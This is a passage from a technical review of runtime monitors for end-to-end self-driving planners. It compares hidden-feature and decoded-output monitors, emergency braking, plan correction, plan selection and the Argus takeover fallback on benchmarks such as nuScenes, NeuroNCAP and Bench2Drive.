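One monitor used VAD's hidden planning features, a vector of 512 numbers. Half of them describe the ego vehicle's relation to other road users and half its relation to the map. A second monitor used 24 numbers available without access to the network's interior: nine for the ego vehicle's state, three for the navigation command and twelve for the six planned waypoints. A third used both sets. Advani and colleagues trained all three on the training scenes only and scored them on the official validation scenes.

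The scores below are AUROCs for several definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Hidden planning features | Ego state, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human driver avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
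| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Contact with the road boundary that the human driver avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The 24 visible numbers did better than the 512 hidden ones on every definition except the last, where the two were level. Adding the hidden features to the visible ones never produced a gain larger than chance could explain.

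The ranking is the same on a practical measure, the failure rate that remains after the vehicle sets aside the 20% of frames that the monitor scores as riskiest. By the second definition in the table, 31.4% of VAD's plans fail. Setting those frames aside lowers the rate to 20.0% with hidden features, 17.1% with the visible numbers and 17.6% with both.

VAD computes its planned trajectory from its hidden features, so an ideal monitor could recover everything in the trajectory from them. But a small network trained on a limited number of scenes can do slightly worse when the hidden features are added, because the 512 extra inputs give it many more chance patterns to fit, and these do not recur in new scenes. The ego state may also contain information that is hard to extract from the hidden features, since Jiang and colleagues left the car's own motion status out of VAD's inputs in their main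 results. In the audit, these small monitors gained nothing measurable from the hidden features, but a larger one might.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. Under the second definition, the hidden features scored 0.844. Ego state and command scored 0.753, and the plan and command scored 0.815, but all three together scored 0.900. If Advani and colleagues had tested only the weaker baselines, they would have concluded that the hidden features were worth having. The overlap rule in the RiskMonitor study is also a weak baseline, at 0.54 and 0.60.

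Advani and colleagues also tried a method that needs no examples of failure. It flags frames whose hidden features are unusual compared with the training data. For VAD it did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the front-camera features and 0.526 for the bird's-eye-view grid. VAD's bad plans apparently do not arise mainly in scenes with unusual features.

### Disagreement with the human driver is not danger

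The 0.924 for VAD in this audit is a score for predicting that a plan will differ from what the human driver did by more than 2 m on average, while RiskMonitor's similar score of 0.92 for the same model is for predicting collisions.

A plan can fail that test on an empty road. If the human drives at a steady 10 m/s and VAD plans a steady 8.8 m/s along the same line, the plan falls 0.6 m behind after half a second and 3.6 m behind after three seconds. The average gap is 2.1 m, so the plan counts as a failure. Such differences are common. After three seconds, 79.2% of VAD's plans are more than 1 m ahead of or behind the human driver, and 31.5% are more than 1 m to one side.

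There is also some circularity, because the distance from the human path depends on the planned trajectory, which the monitor receives as input. Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions in the table, which depend on the road boundary and the true positions of other road users, neither of which the 24 numbers contain.

The last definition is closest to what a collision monitor has to predict. VAD's plans came within 1 m of another vehicle or a pedestrian in 12.8% of frames, and every monitor scored about 0.70. The monitor that used attention to read the hidden features of the 32 road users VAD was most confident about scored 0.697. Advani and colleagues list no score on this definition for a monitor that combines hidden and visible inputs.

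The weakness is clearer in average precision, which is a monitor's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.128, the share of unsafe frames. The three monitors scored between 0.219 and 0.229, less than twice that.

The monitor with 24 inputs receives no information about other road users, yet it scored about as well as the monitors that do. It can only have learned which kinds of driving tend to bring the car close to other road users. The similar scores suggest that the monitors with hidden features may have learned little more than that.

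These results are hard to reconcile with RiskMonitor's 0.92 on the same model and dataset, with the same 1 m safety margin. The studies differ in how they draw the boxes, which plans they count as unsafe, which hidden features they use and how they train the monitor. Advani and colleagues also describe their networks as intentionally lightweight. Any of these could explain part of the gap, but neither study tests which does. Until someone runs both monitors on the same labels, 0.92 is not a reliable estimate of how well hidden features predict collisions in general.

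### Recognising a turn is not recognising a bad turn

The audit also shows that a monitor can get a good AUROC without assessing individual plans. The navigation command (left, right or straight on) alone predicted whether VAD's final direction would be more than 10 degrees off with an AUROC of 0.795. Plans go in the wrong direction far more often in turns, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns.

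A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Of 1,000 frames, 900 are on straight roads, with 18 failures, and 100 are in turns, with 40 failures. A monitor that raises an alarm in every turn flags 40 of the 58 failures (69%) and 60 of the 942 good plans (6%), which gives it an AUROC of about 0.81. But within the turns it gives every plan the same score, so it cannot separate the 40 bad plans from the 60 good ones.

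Similarly, when Advani and colleagues pooled all frames, every real monitor except the one that received only the command had an AUROC of at least 0.910 for wrong direction. Within strongly curved paths, where these failures are most common, every monitor was near chance. The effect was milder for sideways error, which exceeded 1 m in 24.7% of frames on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones. The best AUROC for sideways error fell to about 0.70 on the strongly curved paths.

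This matters more for a vehicle than the pooled score, because an alarm in every turn gives the planner no useful information when the car has to turn anyway. A monitor has to identify which turns are going wrong, so tests should report results for turns and straight roads separately. The same problem could affect any monitor tested on mixed traffic, including RiskMonitor. A stationary car rarely hits anything, so detecting whether the car is moving would by itself raise the AUROC for collisions.

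### Decoded lanes against hidden features

VAD's 24 visible numbers include the plan but no detections, forecasts or map. The second half of the audit tests a decoded perception output, but from LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven camera images and does not plan a path. A frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than half a metre from the true ones.

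A monitor trained on LaneSegNet's hidden features reached an AUROC of 0.780 on 4,439 validation frames, while one that used only the predicted lanes reached 0.825. The second monitor's inputs were 167 numbers calculated from the lanes, including confidence scores, each lane's length and curvature, how consistent its width is, and whether two predicted lanes nearly coincide. An engineer could judge many of these by eye. For example, a lane whose width jumps from 3 m to 5 m and back is probably wrong, and a monitor can learn that without the hidden features.

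Adding the hidden features changed the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). Repeating the comparison with five random starts gave a change of +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). The hidden features might therefore add a little, but a large benefit is unlikely in this set-up.

The failure label does not count lanes that LaneSegNet misses completely, because Advani and colleagues measure the error only for predicted lanes that they can match to a real one. Decoded outputs are least likely to help when the model misses an object, because there is nothing to measure. Hidden features may still contain a trace of the object, as they seemed to in the UniAD scene where the planner attended to a car absent from the detections. *TRIM* (2026) trains a monitor on a 3D object detector's internal activations over several frames to flag frames in which the detector has missed at least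 one object.

### Training on detections and forecasts

Cheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether decoded outputs predict real collisions. FusionMonitor, the monitor in their *EvoEye* study, uses four kinds of signal from Apollo: detected road users, their forecast paths, the planned trajectory, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. It uses no hidden features. Apollo is modular, but its outputs resemble the intermediate outputs of UniAD and VAD.

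FusionMonitor has a small encoder for each of four kinds of signal. The encoders for detections and forecasts process every road user separately and then combine the results, so the number of road users can vary. Another network merges the four signals for each frame, and a final network uses ten successive frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The monitor has about 35,000 parameters and takes 6.26 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor.

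Apollo worked from simulated sensor data, so the tests included its own perception errors. Cheng and colleagues recorded which drives ended in a collision. One set of scenarios had six other vehicles on a highway, with cars cutting in and braking suddenly. The other had five vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection without a protected signal. In the test drives, 2.7% of the highway frames and 8.7% of the intersection frames fell within three seconds of a collision.

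With thresholds set for false alarms in 5% of safe frames, FusionMonitor caught 47.0% of the unsafe highway frames, compared with 31.8% for RSS and 23.1% for time-to-collision. At the intersection, FusionMonitor caught 76.3%, RSS 26.9% and time-to-collision 21.6%. FusionMonitor's AUROC was 0.872 on the highway and 0.965 at the intersection, while neither RSS nor time-to-collision exceeded 0.711 in either setting.

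When the thresholds allowed false alarms in only 1% of safe frames, every monitor missed most of the unsafe highway frames. Time-to-collision caught none, RSS caught 10.8% and FusionMonitor caught 17.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the rules fail partly because safe and dangerous highway scenes can have nearly the same positions and speeds until a car starts to cut in.

FusionMonitor also warned earlier than time-to-collision. At the 5% setting, with three warnings in a row required, its alarms came an average of 2.31 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.48 seconds before it at the intersection, compared with 1.22 and 1.31 seconds for time-to-collision. At 10 m/s, a car travels about 10 m in the extra second. These averages cover only the collisions that each monitor detected.

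FusionMonitor still raises many false alarms. Out of 1,000 highway frames, about 27 are unsafe, and at the 5% setting it catches 13 of them while raising about 49 false alarms. The test data contain 59 unsafe frames per collision, spread over three seconds, which implies about 20 frames per second. At that rate, 1,000 frames last about 50 seconds, so the monitor raises a false alarm about once a second. Ten consecutive warnings take about half a second, which is less time than UniAD needs to produce one new plan.

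The comparison with the rules is also somewhat uneven. FusionMonitor trained on 107 highway drives and 177 intersection drives from the same scenarios as the test drives, while only the rules' thresholds were fitted to these scenarios. Neither rule used Apollo's forecasts or its plan, so the study does not show how well an overlap rule would have performed.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to improve the monitor with a program that searches for simulated drives in which the monitor misses a collision or raises a false alarm, generates similar drives, and retrains the monitor on the results. Five rounds of this raised the share of unsafe highway frames caught at the 5% setting from 47.0% to 53.9%. Retraining on randomly chosen drives raised it to 51.2%, so a large part of the gain came from having more data. At the intersection, the share rose only from 76.3% to 77.6%.

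### What each signal adds

Cheng and colleagues also trained versions of FusionMonitor on only some of the signals. The table gives the AUROC and the F1 score when false alarms occur in 1% of safe frames. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are.

| Signals | Highway AUROC | Highway F1 | Intersection AUROC | Intersection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.826 | 26.1% | 0.957 | 64.8% |
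| Forecasts | 0.786 | 26.6% | 0.960 | 66.0% |
| Detections and forecasts | 0.831 | 26.1% | 0.959 | 61.2% |
| Plan | 0.842 | 6.0% | 0.937 | 36.3% |
| Control commands | 0.797 | 4.3% | 0.932 | 33.7% |
| Plan and control commands | 0.854 | 5.1% | 0.936 | 34.2% |
| All four | 0.872 | 22.2% | 0.965 | 64.1% |

On the highway, the plan on its own has a slightly higher AUROC than the detections but a far lower F1, at 6.0% against 26.1%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones no vehicle could use because they would raise an alarm in half of all safe frames. When false alarms have to be rare, the monitor needs information about the other cars.

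Forecasts and detections performed about equally well, and combining them brought no clear gain. The forecasts begin near each car's present position, so they contain much of the same information as the detections. The monitor also receives ten consecutive frames, so it can infer each car's motion from the detections. However, results varied too much between training runs to rule out a benefit from forecasts. The highway F1 for detections alone had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points over three runs, which also makes the apparent loss from using all four signals unreliable.

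The control commands have a high AUROC at the intersection, 0.932, although they contain nothing about other traffic. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the plan and commands may reveal an inadequate response to a hazard. Another possibility, as with VAD's turns, is that every intersection drive follows the same basic sequence, so the commands may indicate how far the car has got into the junction, where collisions happen. The study does not report results within a single phase of the drive, so it cannot separate these explanations.

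### The missing comparison

Across the studies, trained monitors did better than fixed rules on UniAD, VAD and Apollo, whether they read hidden features or decoded signals. This matters for designs such as *Argus* (2025), which uses predicted motions to check an end-to-end system's trajectories for hazards and takes over control when it finds one. A designer who already has the boxes and forecasts could probably predict collisions better by training a monitor on them than by using an overlap rule alone. However, a single learned score does not identify which road user caused the alarm, so it may be best to run the overlap check alongside it for that purpose.

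These studies don't settle whether hidden features predict collisions better, because each leaves out a different part of the comparison. Xiong and colleagues did not separate the effect of hidden features from the effect of training. Advani and colleagues trained their baseline for VAD but gave it no detections or forecasts. The Apollo results suggest that these are the most useful decoded inputs. In those tests, adding them to the plan and control commands raised F1 from 5.1% to 22.2% on the highway and from 34.2% to 64.1% at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues had those inputs but no hidden features to compare them with.

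As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison needed to settle whether hidden features predict an end-to-end planner's collisions better than its detections and forecasts do. The comparison would keep the planner, the definition of a collision and the type of trained monitor the same, and change only the monitor's inputs. The monitor would first receive the ego state, command and plan, then the detections and forecasts as well, and finally the hidden features. The planner would have to drive in a closed loop, since the VAD audit was an open-loop test. The study would need to report scores at a low false-alarm rate, separately for turns and straight roads.

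If the last step brought a gain, the next check would be which frames it came from. If it came only from frames with missed objects, that would mean the hidden features hold traces of road users the decoder dropped, and a better decoder or a lower confidence cut-off might recover the same benefit in a form that an engineer can inspect. The case for letting the monitor read the hidden features directly would be stronger if the gain were spread over all frames.

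## What happens when an alarm is allowed to brake or change the plan?

When a monitor rejects a plan, the vehicle can stop, adjust the plan or switch to another. In simulated emergencies, braking on RiskMonitor's alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 88.6% to 23.0%. However, that test could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking, and methods that correct or replace the plan fail in other ways.

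### Stopping the vehicle

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built the emergencies in *NeuroNCAP* from 14 recorded nuScenes drives. They removed all moving road users, put one vehicle on a collision course, and set the speeds so that the ego vehicle would crash after about four seconds unless it reacted. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

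They also tested a simple braking rule based on UniAD's own detections. The ego vehicle holds its speed unless UniAD detects an object in a corridor straight ahead, in which case it brakes. The corridor extends 2 m to each side and as far forward as the vehicle travels in two seconds, which is 20 m at 10 m/s. Xiong and colleagues later connected RiskMonitor to UniAD's controller, so that the vehicle braked fully whenever the predicted risk exceeded a threshold.

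The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's plan without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD with its occupancy-based correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| Braking for objects in the forward corridor | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Braking on RiskMonitor's alarm | 9.0 | 53.0 | 7.0 | 23.0 |

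When UniAD drove on its uncorrected plans, it hit the stationary vehicle in 87.8% of runs, although it had detected that vehicle at least 97% of the time at distances of 5 to 25 m. With the corridor rule, which used the same detections, only 9.6% of runs ended in a crash. UniAD's outputs therefore contained the information needed to avoid most of these crashes, but the planner did not act on it.

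The corridor rule never prevented a head-on or side collision. A crossing vehicle can stay outside the corridor until it is too late to stop. For an oncoming vehicle, Ljungbergh and colleagues expected braking to reduce only the impact speed, and it did. They award five points for avoiding a crash and up to four for reducing the impact speed. In head-on scenarios, the rule scored 1.80, compared with 0.10 for UniAD's uncorrected plans. A score of 1.80 implies that the average impact speed was about 55% of what it would have been with no reaction.

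RiskMonitor nevertheless avoided almost half of the head-on crashes by braking. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's information about how other road users are moving, which let it react from farther away than the corridor rule. The test set-up may also have helped, because the oncoming vehicle follows a fixed path and an ego vehicle that stops early may never reach the point where the paths meet. Xiong and colleagues don't report impact speeds for the remaining crashes.

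Their headline figure is a 66.5% reduction in collisions, without a stated baseline. It matches the corrected version of UniAD:

$$\frac{68.7-23.0}{68.7}=66.5\%$$

Measured against UniAD's uncorrected plans, the reduction would be 74.0%, so the headline uses the harder comparison.

Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on some of the NeuroNCAP recordings and found that it detects collisions almost perfectly when training and test data come from the same recording. They do not say whether they left the training recordings out of the braking test. If they did not, 23.0% is too favourable. If they did, the comparison is uneven, because the other three rows of the table are Ljungbergh and colleagues' results for the whole benchmark.

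Even without a monitor, newer planners crash less often in this test. *ImagiDrive* (2025) lists collision rates of 65.5% for Impromptu VLA, a planner based on a vision-language model, and 44.9% for the best version of its own planner. That version still hit the stationary vehicle in 33.8% of runs, over three times as often as with the corridor rule.

### The cost of needless braking

Neither study measured the harm from needless braking, and NeuroNCAP can't be used to measure it, because a crash is always imminent and no car is following. A device that ignored the cameras and always braked at once would be useless on a road, but in NeuroNCAP it would avoid every stationary vehicle and probably most of the crossing ones. At 10 m/s the car is about 40 m from the collision, and braking at 6 m/s² stops it within 8.3 m.

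RiskMonitor is less crude than that, but its alarms are less selective here than on nuScenes. Its AUROC was 0.71 on NeuroNCAP recordings kept out of its training. About 46% of the moments in that test set led to a collision. At a threshold that caught 70% of those moments, 59.4% of the alarms were correct, so the monitor also flagged about 40% of the safe moments. Xiong and colleagues do not give the threshold they used for braking, so readers cannot work out how often the same setting would stop a car in ordinary traffic.

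A needless stop can cause a crash. Suppose two cars drive at 10 m/s with 8 m between them, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom object. It stops after 6.25 m. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard, but hits the front car at about 5.7 m/s. If the front car had slowed at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind would have stopped in time. The AI Incident Database, which *Argus* cites, lists a case in which a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a multi-car pile-up.

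Weaker alarms could therefore trigger gentler braking, with full braking reserved for high and persistent risk. Xiong and colleagues tested only full braking. A test that measures the benefit of graded braking would need cars behind that react to the braking, and long stretches of uneventful driving.

### Correcting the plan

UniAD's own correction keeps the car moving and shifts the planned waypoints away from cells that UniAD predicts will be occupied. In Hu and colleagues' formulation, it searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

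$$\lambda_{\text{coord}}\lVert\tau-\hat\tau\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{obs}}\sum_t\sum_{(x,y)\in S_t}\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\tau_t-(x,y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The first term penalises distance from the original plan $\hat\tau$. The second adds a penalty for each cell in $S_t$, the set of occupied cells within 5 m of the waypoint $\tau_t$. This penalty is highest at the cell and falls with distance, so it pushes the waypoint away. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the two terms, and $\sigma$ sets how far each cell's penalty extends.

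This correction cut UniAD's rate of collisions with the stationary vehicle from 87.8% to 34.8%, but its rate of collisions from the side fell only from 79.6% to 78.8%. Ljungbergh and colleagues note that the correction does not fully account for the ego vehicle's size, so it sometimes moves the plan too little and the car clips the obstacle. They also note that it moves each waypoint separately, which can make a crash worse.

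For example, suppose a stopped van covers the road from 10 to 14 m ahead, and two successive waypoints, half a second apart, lie at 11 m and 13 m. The cells push the first waypoint back towards the car and the second forward, perhaps to 9 m and 15 m, which raises the planned speed between them from 4 m/s to 12 m/s. In some of Ljungbergh and colleagues' runs, the corrected plan made the car steer into the other vehicle and accelerate just before impact.

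*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of turns at junctions, shows a related fault in UniAD's correction. UniAD's network produces a smooth curve, but the correction often moves single points by more than a metre and leaves a kink. The correction also does not use the map of drivable area that UniAD predicts. When it moved a point by more than a metre, it took a plan off the drivable area in 4.6% of cases and brought one back onto it in 0.6%. The kinks were equally common in successful and failed turns, so they do not explain the failures.

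Ljungbergh and colleagues also added the correction to VAD, where it helped more, cutting the average collision rate from 92.5% to 50.7%. VAD has no occupancy map, so they made one by marking every forecast path, however unlikely, as occupied. This overstates how much of the road is blocked and makes the plan more cautious, which may explain part of the gain. NeuroNCAP does not penalize excess caution, whether it comes from braking or from a changed plan.

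InterFuser, an earlier end-to-end model, corrected only the speed. It limited the car's speed based on the objects it predicted, using a linear program, a standard method for optimising under fixed limits, to find a safe value. Changing only the speed avoids adding a kink to the planned path or steering the car off the road, but it doesn't let the car steer around an oncoming vehicle.

### Choosing another plan

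A planner that produces many candidate plans can reject the dangerous ones instead of repairing them. The planner in *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras and LiDAR and starts with 256 typical trajectories taken from human driving. It quickly assesses each one and keeps 128. For each of these, it predicts how other road users would move if the ego vehicle followed that plan.

It then estimates $p^{i,j}(h)$, the probability that plan $j$ avoids a collision with road user $i$ at time step $h$, and multiplies the results over all $N$ road users and $H$ time steps:

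$$P^{\,j}=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{h=1}^{H}p^{i,j}(h)$$

SafeDrive combines this with other scores, including those for staying on the road, progress and comfort, and picks the plan with the best total. Like an overlap check, it can identify which road user ruled out a plan and when. Multiplying over time steps overstates the risk here too. With ten road users, eight time steps and a 1% risk for each user at each step, the product is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45. The product can therefore rank plans, but it is not a true probability.

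On the NAVSIM benchmark, SafeDrive's plans caused 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%. Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of using collision information within SafeDrive:

- One overall safety score for each plan gave a no-collision score of 99.2%.
- Discarding plans that overlap the forecast paths of other road users gave 99.3%.
- The learned scores for each road user and time step gave 99.5%.

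The overlap filter therefore added almost nothing, which fits how poorly fixed overlap rules work as collision alarms. The learned scores did better, but the differences are small. NAVSIM counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, and other road users in its simulation do not react to the ego vehicle. A plan that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind would probably not lose points for that collision.

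The choice of plan also depends on how well the model detects objects. Switching to a stronger perception network raised SafeDrive's overall NAVSIM score from 89.6 to 91.6. The same switch raised the score of DiffusionDrive, a planner without this kind of safety scoring, only from 88.3 to 88.6. Better detections seem to help a planner more when it uses them to check its plans.

In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, SafeDrive completed 42.4% of routes without a violation, compared with 16.4% for UniAD. The two models differ in sensors and design as well as in safety scoring, so the scoring alone does not account for this gap. Kim and colleagues show a failure in which a stopped car's door starts to open, a pedestrian steps out, and SafeDrive's planned path hits the pedestrian. They describe the safety scores as proxies based on the model's own predictions, not formal safety guarantees.

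Choosing among plans works only if at least one of them is safe. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, illustrate this with a red light whose state the car receives by radio. Every candidate plan from SparseDrive enters the junction, so no new ranking can make it stop. Their own planner samples 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow, and gives each a cost between 0 and 100 at every time step. An outside signal $E$ between 0 and 1 can then override that cost:

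$$C^{\text{repair}}=(1-E)\,C+E\cdot 100$$

With a learned cost of 20, a signal of 0.5 raises the cost to 60 and a signal of 1 raises it to 100. In the red-light example, this leaves plans that stop in time. A runtime monitor could supply such a signal, so its alarm would change which plan the vehicle chooses instead of triggering the brakes. Abouelazm and colleagues show the override only in this example. A vehicle would also still need a fallback for when every sampled plan is dangerous.

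### Argus: taking over and handing back

*Argus* has a fallback that can brake and steer. The framework checks the planned trajectory with a separate perception model, BEVFormer, which computes the positions, sizes, headings and speeds of other road users from camera images. If an end-to-end model such as UniAD misses a bus, BEVFormer may still detect it. Argus does not use the end-to-end model's detections or forecasts, so it can also monitor planners that output only a trajectory.

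Argus checks for three hazards:

- **Collision.** Argus extrapolates the ego vehicle's motion from the acceleration and steering in its plan, and the motion of other vehicles from their latest changes in speed and heading. Pedestrians continue straight at constant speed. It tests the resulting boxes for overlap over the next three seconds. To allow for growing errors, the ego box expands to 130% of its size over that time and the boxes of other vehicles to 200%.
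- **Missed stop.** Stop signs and red lights become virtual boxes on the road. The plan fails if the car would pass through one without coming to a stop.
- **Stalling.** The car is almost stationary with no stop signal to explain it.

Argus ignores a predicted collision if the predicted time of impact is later than it was in the previous frame, because the planner may already be braking. However, it considers only one possible path for each vehicle. In the earlier crossing example, it would extrapolate the other car straight into the ego vehicle's path, even if a forecast gave that car a 70% chance of yielding.

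Argus stores recent check results in short buffers so that a single bad frame doesn't trigger a takeover. In the settings for UniAD, it takes over when four of the last five checks found a collision hazard, or when four of the last five found a missed stop. It takes over for stalling only when every check in the buffer detected it. During a takeover, Argus keeps checking the planner's new trajectories, and it returns control after 20 consecutive checks find no hazard.

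The fallback first draws a path to the next navigation point, with a detour around static obstacles if necessary. It then sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle. For speed $v$, gap $s$ and closing speed $\Delta v$, the acceleration is

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

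Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, which Argus sets to 72% of the speed limit, and $s^*$ is the gap the car should keep. The minimum gap $s_0$ is 4 m and the time gap $T$ is 0.25 seconds. Argus applies the formula to the nearest vehicle on the path, to every road user it predicts the car will hit, and to obstacles and stop signals, and then uses the lowest resulting speed.

The remaining two settings are a maximum acceleration $a$ of 11 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate $b$ of 20 m/s². No ordinary car can brake at 20 m/s², and the high values make the fallback brake late. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the desired speed is 10 m/s. A car at that speed with a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead would brake at 2.7 m/s². If the vehicle first appeared 10 m ahead, the formula would require braking at 10.7 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver.

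*Argus* guarantees that, if perception and the model of vehicle motion are accurate, the monitor detects every hazard it defines and the fallback neither runs into a vehicle ahead nor stalls. The guarantee does not cover collisions in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind.

### Results with real and perfect perception

The tests ran three end-to-end planners (TCP, UniAD and VAD) on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. Each planner drove alone, with Argus, and with a version of Argus that received the true positions of all road users and signals from the simulator. The planners still used their normal sensors. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes in time without a violation.

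| Planner | Success alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception | Collisions per km alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus raised UniAD's success rate by 25 percentage points, and perfect perception added another 13, so camera-based perception achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with perfect perception. But 48% of UniAD's routes still failed with perfect perception, so better detection alone would not prevent these failures. Their causes must include at least one of wrong predictions of how other road users will move, late takeovers, and poor driving by the fallback.

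Perfect perception meets one condition of the guarantee, but UniAD still had 3.90 collisions per kilometre with it on these hazard-filled routes. Extrapolation is a likely weak point, because a car's exact current position is not enough to predict that it will turn in a second.

Perfect perception mattered most for overtaking. UniAD succeeded on 13% of overtaking routes alone, 22% with Argus and 51% with perfect perception. On emergency-braking routes, Argus raised success from 20% to 65%, and perfect perception raised it to 77%. Braking for something ahead probably requires less precise perception than steering around it through other traffic.

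*Argus* reports an average improvement of 150% in driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. This figure is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on Bench2Drive with a 247% gain on a set of much longer routes, where UniAD's score rose only from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100 and no planner finished any route successfully, with or without Argus.

*Argus* also compares a takeover with a correction on Apollo, the modular driving system. Apollo alone succeeded on 12.7% of the Bench2Drive routes. It succeeded on 30.5% with REDriver, which corrects plans that would break traffic rules, and on 36.8% with Argus, which takes over.

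Even a good alarm needs a capable fallback. On a ten-route subset, UniAD had no collisions with the full fallback, but 12.3 per kilometre when the fallback considered only the nearest vehicle on its path and could not plan detours.

### Needless takeovers and handing control back

With UniAD, 66% of Argus's takeovers were necessary, and Argus missed about 5% of violations. *Argus* counts a takeover as necessary if a violation would otherwise follow within three seconds. This is hard to establish because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would prove it was needed, and *Argus* does not explain how it handled such cases.

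The other third of takeovers were needless, but they were less disruptive than a needless emergency stop because the fallback keeps driving, usually somewhat more slowly, and brakes hard only if something is close ahead. The results do not separate rear-end collisions from other kinds, so it is unclear whether takeovers made rear-end collisions more common.

In tests on the ten-route subset, needless takeovers caused harm. When one positive check was enough to take over, Argus missed no violations, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary and UniAD succeeded on 30% of routes. When four of five checks had to be positive, Argus still missed no violations and UniAD's success rate doubled to 60%. Requiring all five made Argus react too slowly, so it missed a third of violations and UniAD's success rate fell to 20%. Enlarging the boxes too much had a similar effect to taking over too readily.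 These differences are rough because each route counts for ten percentage points.

Returning control is also risky, because the planner that caused the takeover has not changed. If Argus returns control after one or two safe plans, the planner may repeat its mistake, but if Argus waits too long, the simpler fallback drives more of the route. Success rates were 40%, 60% and 50% when Argus required 10, 20 and 40 safe checks in a row, respectively. Xiong and colleagues describe no separate rule for resuming the journey after RiskMonitor brakes, and NeuroNCAP tests only the emergency itself. Argus does not need a human to take over, which matters at SAE Level 4 and above, where the system must provide its own fallback.

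The buffer settings may not transfer to a real car, because the delay they cause depends on how fast the planner runs. In the simulator, which advances in 0.05-second steps, four consecutive checks span 0.15 seconds and 20 span about one second. On the road, with one check per plan and UniAD taking 0.53 seconds to compute each frame, the same checks would span 1.6 seconds and about ten seconds.

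## When do the model's own outputs mislead the monitor?

A monitor that checks UniAD's plan against UniAD's own detections can catch a plan that conflicts with them, but not one that agrees with wrong detections. The harm from a wrong output depends on the kind of error, and some errors only cause false alarms.

### How each error reaches the alarm

A monitor can miss a hazard that the driving model fails to detect. In one simulated NeuroNCAP run that Xiong and colleagues show, UniAD outputs no box for a bus in front of the ego vehicle. RiskMonitor predicted no crash, and the car crashed a few steps later. RiskMonitor reads hidden features instead of boxes, but its features for other traffic cover only the road users that UniAD has detected, so they contained no information about the bus. An overlap rule would not have raised an alarm either, because it had no box to test.

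In one nuScenes frame, the ego vehicle is driving straight and the front camera shows nothing coming towards it, but UniAD outputs a false road user approaching head-on. The overlap rule then reports a collision. If that alarm triggered the brakes, the car would stop unnecessarily.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the rule's low accuracy mainly to false alarms, but their figures suggest that it also misses many hazards. On UniAD, the rule's precision is 7.26% whether it has to catch half of the unsafe plans or all of them. This is probably because more than half of the unsafe plans scored exactly zero, so the rule could catch half of them only by flagging every plan.

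**A wrong forecast.** In another frame, a white car to the left drives in the same direction as the ego vehicle, but UniAD forecasts that it will go the opposite way, which again triggers the overlap rule. The reverse error is more dangerous because the rule does not trigger when a forecast wrongly shows a car staying out of the ego vehicle's path.

A monitor can miss a hazard when the model outputs a wrong position or speed. Xiong and colleagues suspect that RiskMonitor missed one collision because UniAD's motion features represented a stationary object as moving. The same error can stop a fixed rule from raising an alarm. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and a stopped van is 18 m ahead. With the braking values used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the safe distance to a stopped vehicle is 20.4 m, so the rule raises an alarm. If the model outputs a speed of 10 m/s for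 the van, the safe distance drops to 14.1 m and the rule raises no alarm. An overlap check also fails, because the forecast has the van moving forward at the ego vehicle's speed.

In another collision that the monitor missed, UniAD placed an object closer than it was. That error should make an alarm more likely, so it probably does not explain the miss.

If an object type was absent from the training data, such as an overturned lorry or a deer, the detector may output no box, or a box with the wrong class and an unsuitable forecast. A wrong box can still have a high confidence score. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) note in their survey, *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, that neural networks often make confident errors on data unlike their training data.

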